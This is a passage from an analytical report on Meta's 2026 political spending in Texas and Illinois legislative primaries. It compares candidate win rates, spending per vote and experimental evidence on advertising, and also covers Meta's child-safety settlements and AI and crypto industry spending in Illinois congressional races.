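On August 26, both states announced settlements with Meta over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Texas had pursued its own case and will receive more than $1 billion (Klibanoff, 2026, *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case*). Illinois will receive up to nearly $768 million from the much larger multistate settlement, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

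These sums are far larger than Meta's election spending. The Texas settlement is over 700 times what Meta gave its Texas committee in February, and the Illinois share could be about a thousand times what it gave its Illinois committee. Texas had already obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in a 2024 settlement over biometric data. Together, the two Texas settlements equal about a quarter of the $10 billion Meta said in October 2025 it had invested in the state.

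Meta also accepted the kind of limits that legislators in both states had been discussing. Under the multistate agreement, children are limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for five years, with forced pauses, no access to their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit becomes one hour a day on each platform, for ten years. The Texas agreement also includes a two-hour limit for teenagers, stricter age checks and nighttime restrictions.

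These terms cover some of the limits Pritzker wanted for minors, but they restrict when and how long children use the platforms more than how the algorithms choose what to show them. They also don't bind Meta's competitors, whereas a state law could.

There is no evidence that the settlements led to the refunds. ATEP had begun returning money in July, before the states announced the settlements, and $25 million would cover only about 0.14% of the roughly $18 billion that Meta may have to pay, too little to make much difference.

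In Illinois the settlement soon became a budget question. Stacy Davis Gates, president of the Illinois Federation of Teachers, wanted the state to spend its share on education. Pritzker was unenthusiastic because the Chicago schools' shortfall comes back every year, and he thought "one-time money should really be used for one-time needs" (Moore, 2026, *Pritzker pours cold water on using Meta windfall for Chicago Schools funding*). The one-time settlement could bring Illinois nearly four times what he had expected his social media fee to raise in a year.

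## Whether the spending changed any result

Meta's money probably didn't decide any of the sixteen primaries it spent money on, including Kelly Hancock's, though Paul Kendrick's win in Chicago is the hardest to be sure about. All eleven legislative candidates Meta supported in Texas won their March primaries, but only one of its four in Illinois did. The difference comes mostly from the kinds of candidates Meta chose. Lee counted ten winners in Texas because Brett Ligon still had a special election in May, but the Texas Tribune reported that Ligon also won the March nomination by a wide margin.

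### How often incumbents win anyway

Eight of the eleven Texans were state House members seeking reelection. According to Ballotpedia's *Incumbents defeated in state legislative elections, 2026*, 74 Republicans in the Texas House ran for reelection. Of these, 45 had no primary opponent, and 27 of the other 29 won their primaries.

The vote counts in *2026 Texas House of Representatives election*, an online encyclopedia article, show that all eight of Meta's incumbents had opponents, so the fair comparison is with those 29:

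| Texas House Republicans with a primary opponent | Ran | Won | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by Meta | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Not supported by Meta | 21 | 19 | 90% |

At the 90% rate, eight incumbents would have won 7.2 races on average. Even if Meta's money caused the entire difference, it saved less than one seat. The difference could easily be luck. If Meta had drawn its eight names at random from the 29, the chance of picking neither of the two losers would have been 21/29 × 20/28, or 52%.

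Winning every race would have been more impressive in 2024, when the primary was much harder for incumbents. Ballotpedia's *29 of 46 Republican incumbents facing challengers in the Texas House advance* (2024) recorded the primary results, and after the runoffs 15 of those 46 had lost. At that rate, eight incumbents would have had about a 4% chance of all surviving.

Meta also stayed out of the close races. It supported none of the six House Republicans who kept their nominations in 2026 with less than 56% of the vote, nor the two who lost theirs. Among the incumbents it did support, Helen Kerwin had the lowest share, at 66%.

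Angelia Orr's race looks more like one that outside money could have decided. The Tribune reported that Texans for Lawsuit Reform's committee spent $424,000 defending her and a casino group's committee spent $146,000. Together, that comes to $24 for every vote cast in her primary, which she won with 56%.

### Open seats, and the four in Illinois

Excluding incumbents, the candidates Meta backed won three of four races in Texas, where only Hancock lost, and one of three in Illinois. The Texas record is still better, but a different result in a single race would close much of the gap.

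The Texas winners had advantages besides Meta's spending. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had endorsed Ligon and David Cook, and the Tribune took their wins as a sign of his strength. Trent Ashby won without Patrick's endorsement, beating Rhonda Ward by about 25 points. Almost all of Ward's funding came from a single $2 million donation by an East Texas businessman, about ten times what Meta spent on Ashby.

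Meta's record in Illinois, which IPM Newsroom called "a dismal showing", was only slightly worse than expected by chance. If all candidates in each open-seat race had the same odds, Kendrick had a 25% chance against three opponents, Adam Braun 20% against four, and Aja Kearney 50% against one. Jaime Andrade was an incumbent with an opponent, and 99 of 112 Illinois Democrats in that position (88%) won from 2010 to 2024, according to Ballotpedia. The four chances add up to 1.8 expected wins, and the probability of winning one or none is a little over a third.

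Equal odds are a crude assumption, since a well-endorsed candidate like Kendrick starts ahead. The calculation does show how little four races can establish.

Of the 92 Democratic legislators in Illinois who ran again, eight had primary opponents, and Andrade was the only one to lose.

### Dollars per vote

Dividing Meta's spending in each primary by the votes cast there gives a rough measure of how much advertising each voter could have seen.

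| Candidate | Votes cast in the race | Meta's spending per vote | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | 2.07 million | $0.24 | 24% |
| Janie Lopez | 8,784 | $1.02 | 69% |
| Cole Hefner | 29,354 | $1.29 | 76% |
| Caroline Harris Davila | 17,830 | $1.29 | 87% |
| Helen Kerwin | 20,959 | $1.29 to $1.43 | 66% |
| Morgan Meyer | 21,632 | $1.34 | 67% |
| Pat Curry | 20,282 | $1.33 to $1.48 | 69% |
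| Cody Harris | 25,769 | $1.47 | 75% |
| Lacey Hull | 13,074 | $1.61 | 71% |
| Trent Ashby | About 115,000 | $1.68 | 62% |
| Brett Ligon | 88,529 | $1.72 | 74% |
| Paul Kendrick | 16,784 | $13.70 | 48% |

Meta spent a similar amount per vote on each of these Texas legislative candidates, between $1.02 and $1.72, whether they were committee chairmen or newcomers and whether the seat was safe or open. The super PAC seems to have bought roughly the same package in every race and paid more where there were more voters to reach. That would explain why Meyer got less support than Hefner despite chairing the tax committee, since about 7,700 more people voted in Hefner's district.

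Giving candidates a standard package of support is a sensible way for a super PAC to become known to likely winners, but it is poorly suited to rescuing a candidate in trouble, who needs more help than a safe one.

Kendrick's figure is about ten times the Texas House rate. If Meta's advertising changed a result anywhere, his race is the most likely place.

### Meta's share of the money in three races

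Meta's $495,000 for Hancock was about 3% of the $16 million that the three leading candidates for comptroller had reported spending by the last week of the race. Hancock lost by 34 points, so even several times as much probably would not have changed the result.

The AI industry group American Mission accounted for a much larger share of the advertising for some candidates in Texas congressional primaries that month. It spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, a Republican, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, The Texas Tribune reported. He was one of three candidates it backed who won nominations in crowded fields. Those wins don't prove the group made the difference, but they are better evidence of influence than the wins of the eight incumbents Meta supported against weak opponents.

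Andrade lost to Miguel Alvelo Rivera by more than 11 points, although his side had more money. His own funds and the outside spending on his side, including attacks on his opponent, came to about $900,000 by mid-March. The known money behind Alvelo Rivera was about $134,000 as of late February. Because that figure is older, the real gap was probably smaller than seven to one.

Meta was the only outside spender reported in Kendrick's race, so its share of the spending there was probably higher than in either of the other races. Kendrick finished about 4,100 votes ahead of Litcy Kurisinkal. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so Meta's advertising would have had to move more than 2,000 people from her to him, about a quarter of his voters, to change the result. If it worked only by bringing him voters who would otherwise have stayed home, it would have needed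 about 4,100 of them.

### What experiments on advertising have found

The effect of campaign advertising is hard to measure from election results because groups often support candidates who would win anyway. The best evidence comes from experiments that show ads to randomly chosen voters and withhold them from others.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Meta's own platforms. The researchers removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks, in samples of about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on how favorably people saw the candidates. That finding may not apply to Paul Kendrick's race, because nearly everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and few people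 in Lincoln Park probably had one of Kendrick.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and other kinds of campaign contact. Their best estimate of the effect on how people vote in general elections was zero, but they found signs of persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't rely on a party label.

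Mail can sway votes in that kind of contest. Rogers and Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, studied a political committee that mailed voting guides to households in randomly chosen Oregon precincts in 2008. The guides shifted votes by a few percentage points, probably enough to defeat two measures that would otherwise have passed.

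The closest parallel to Meta's digital campaign is an experiment in Broockman and Green's *Do Online Advertisements Increase Political Candidates' Name Recognition or Favorability?* (2014). Legislative candidates showed large numbers of Facebook ads to randomly chosen parts of their districts for a week. In telephone surveys afterward, some voters in those areas remembered the ads, but voters there were no more likely than others to recognize or like the candidates.

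None of these studies tested a state legislative primary with several weeks of mail and digital ads, so they give only a rough sense of scale. If Meta's advertising moved 5% of all voters from an opponent to its candidate, which is a generous assumption, it would have changed the margin by ten points. Kendrick led by 24 points, Ashby by 25 and Kerwin by 32, so even on that assumption all three would have won without it. The margin in Cook's race may have been smaller, but the Tribune described it as significant.

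The same calculation works for the losers. Andrade came closest, and another ten points would still have left him just short.

### The congressional primaries in Illinois

AI and cryptocurrency groups also spent money on the Illinois congressional primaries on March 17, and their budgets were far larger. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the groups lost more often than they won. The largest spender was Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Tech Influence Watch, a project that tracks the two industries' political money, reports how much Think Big, the AI group, spent.

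| Race | Industry spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Fairshake, over $10 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |
| 7th District | Fairshake, nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford | Ford won |
| 2nd District | Fairshake, over $800,000 against Robert Peters | Peters lost to Donna Miller |
| 2nd District | Think Big, $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost to Miller |
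| 8th District | Think Big, $1.14 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |

As in the state races, the win rate depends on which races are counted. The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?*, an opinion piece, says the crypto groups lost two of the four races where they spent millions. CBS News also counts a win in the 13th District, which would make it two losses in five. Miller beat both Peters and Jackson in the 2nd District, which was a success for the crypto groups but a failure for the AI groups.

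The wins are hard to credit to any one donor. Bean won in a crowded field with 31.8% of the vote, and Semafor reported that her biggest outside supporter was an affiliate of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, not Think Big.

Sources also disagree about whether a rival AI group spent against Jackson. Brown wrote that a committee funded by the AI company Anthropic spent about $1 million against him. Transformer reported that the committee filed to spend that much but backed out after Illinois Democrats objected. Transformer is probably right, since Tech Influence Watch attributes all the AI groups' Illinois spending to Think Big. Jackson therefore seems to have lost without a rival AI group spending against him, though he also had a fraud conviction.

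These results support only a modest conclusion about Meta, that a group could spend far more than it did and still lose a Democratic primary in Illinois that spring. The comparison is otherwise weak. The congressional groups paid for television and attacked their opponents, while Meta paid for positive mail and digital ads. The congressional groups' candidates were often well known, the press covered the funding closely, and several outside groups were usually competing over the same seat, none of which was true of Kendrick's race.

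### Whether Meta's support hurt its candidates

Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project argues that the Illinois losses turned industry money into a liability. She told Transformer that such money gives opponents a reason to attack a candidate as too close to corporations, and that the losses will "embolden accountability advocates".

Braun's race best fits the argument that Meta's support hurt the candidates it backed. Demi Palecek, who beat him, attacked him over that support, but also over DraftKings' support and his work as a lobbyist. Nobody has published a poll that could separate the effects of these attacks. In the other two races that Meta-backed candidates lost, Meta hardly came up.

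Kendrick's win is evidence against the theory that Meta's support hurt candidates among Chicago Democrats. Meta spent more on him than on anyone else in Illinois, and he still got twice the vote of his nearest opponent. His voters may not have known that Meta was backing him, though, since the name "Making Our Tomorrow" doesn't mention the company.

Voters' ignorance could matter more generally, because a backlash depends on someone telling them about the money and giving them a reason to care. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that people are wary of AI and crypto but "don't know what to think yet".

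At a February forum in the 9th Congressional District race, the moderators asked the candidates whether they took money from Trump donors, and only Laura Fine held up a "yes" sign. Her opponent Daniel Biss promoted the clip, and Semafor credits it with driving down her support. That fight was over AIPAC's money, however, and involved millions of dollars and a lot of reporting. Palecek tried the same thing in a much smaller race by calling Mark Zuckerberg a "MAGA billionaire."

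The Texas results don't support Connolly's claim, even though the committee there had "Meta" in its name. So her claim is plausible as a warning to future candidates in Democratic primaries, but mostly unproven as an explanation for what happened in these four races.

### Small markets, access and fear

Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, a campaign finance group aligned with the Democratic Party, told Lee that this kind of spending can be very effective in legislative races, particularly in small media markets such as rural Texas. Lee quoted her just after describing the committee that Elon Musk supported, so Muller may not have been referring specifically to Meta's ads.

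Television advertising is cheap in small markets, but Waltens reported that Meta's committee mainly bought mail, phone calls and digital ads. Those cost about the same per voter in Houston as in East Texas. Hefner and Harris, two of the rural members the committee supported, each won by around 50 points. They would almost certainly have won without the advertising, so their races can't show whether it worked. Ashby's race was a better test, but more of the known money there supported the losing candidate.

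Muller also said that money lets companies effectively buy favorable treatment from legislators and that it discourages officeholders from opposing the industry. Both claims could be true even if the spending changed no results, and each needs its own evidence.

Backing safe winners is a good way to gain access, because a company that wants a legislator to return its calls needs that legislator to be in office and to remember the help. By that measure Texas went fairly well for Meta, since five of its eight House members and all three of its Senate candidates also won in November. In Illinois, its only successful candidate was Kendrick. Any better treatment of Meta would show up in bills, amendments and votes from January 2027, but even then it will be hard to tell whether legislators are acting out of gratitude or because they agree with the company.

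Political spending can deter legislators who are never targeted, so a count of wins and losses could miss this effect completely. Deterrence does need a believable threat, and Fairshake made one in Illinois. Semafor reported that the group was spending more than $3 million to attack Peters and Ford, who had both voted to regulate crypto in the state legislature. Any colleague could see the connection between the vote and the ads. Peters lost but Ford won, so the lesson for other legislators was mixed.

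Meta promised to stay positive in Illinois, and in both states it advertised for candidates without tying the ads to any vote. Some people in Springfield still worried about what Meta could do with the rest of its $65 million, and a legislator might too. But Andrade lost despite Meta's support, so legislators could also see that its support would not necessarily protect them.

Early signs suggest that the most important officials were not afraid of Meta's spending. Republican Senator Joan Huffman raised the idea of repealing the Texas tax exemption a month after the primary, and Governor JB Pritzker paused the Illinois incentives in June. Both were hard to frighten, since Huffman chaired the Senate Finance Committee and Pritzker had put at least $5 million of his own money into a super PAC that spring. A first-term House member facing a difficult primary might be more cautious, and there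 would be no record of a bill that member decided not to file.
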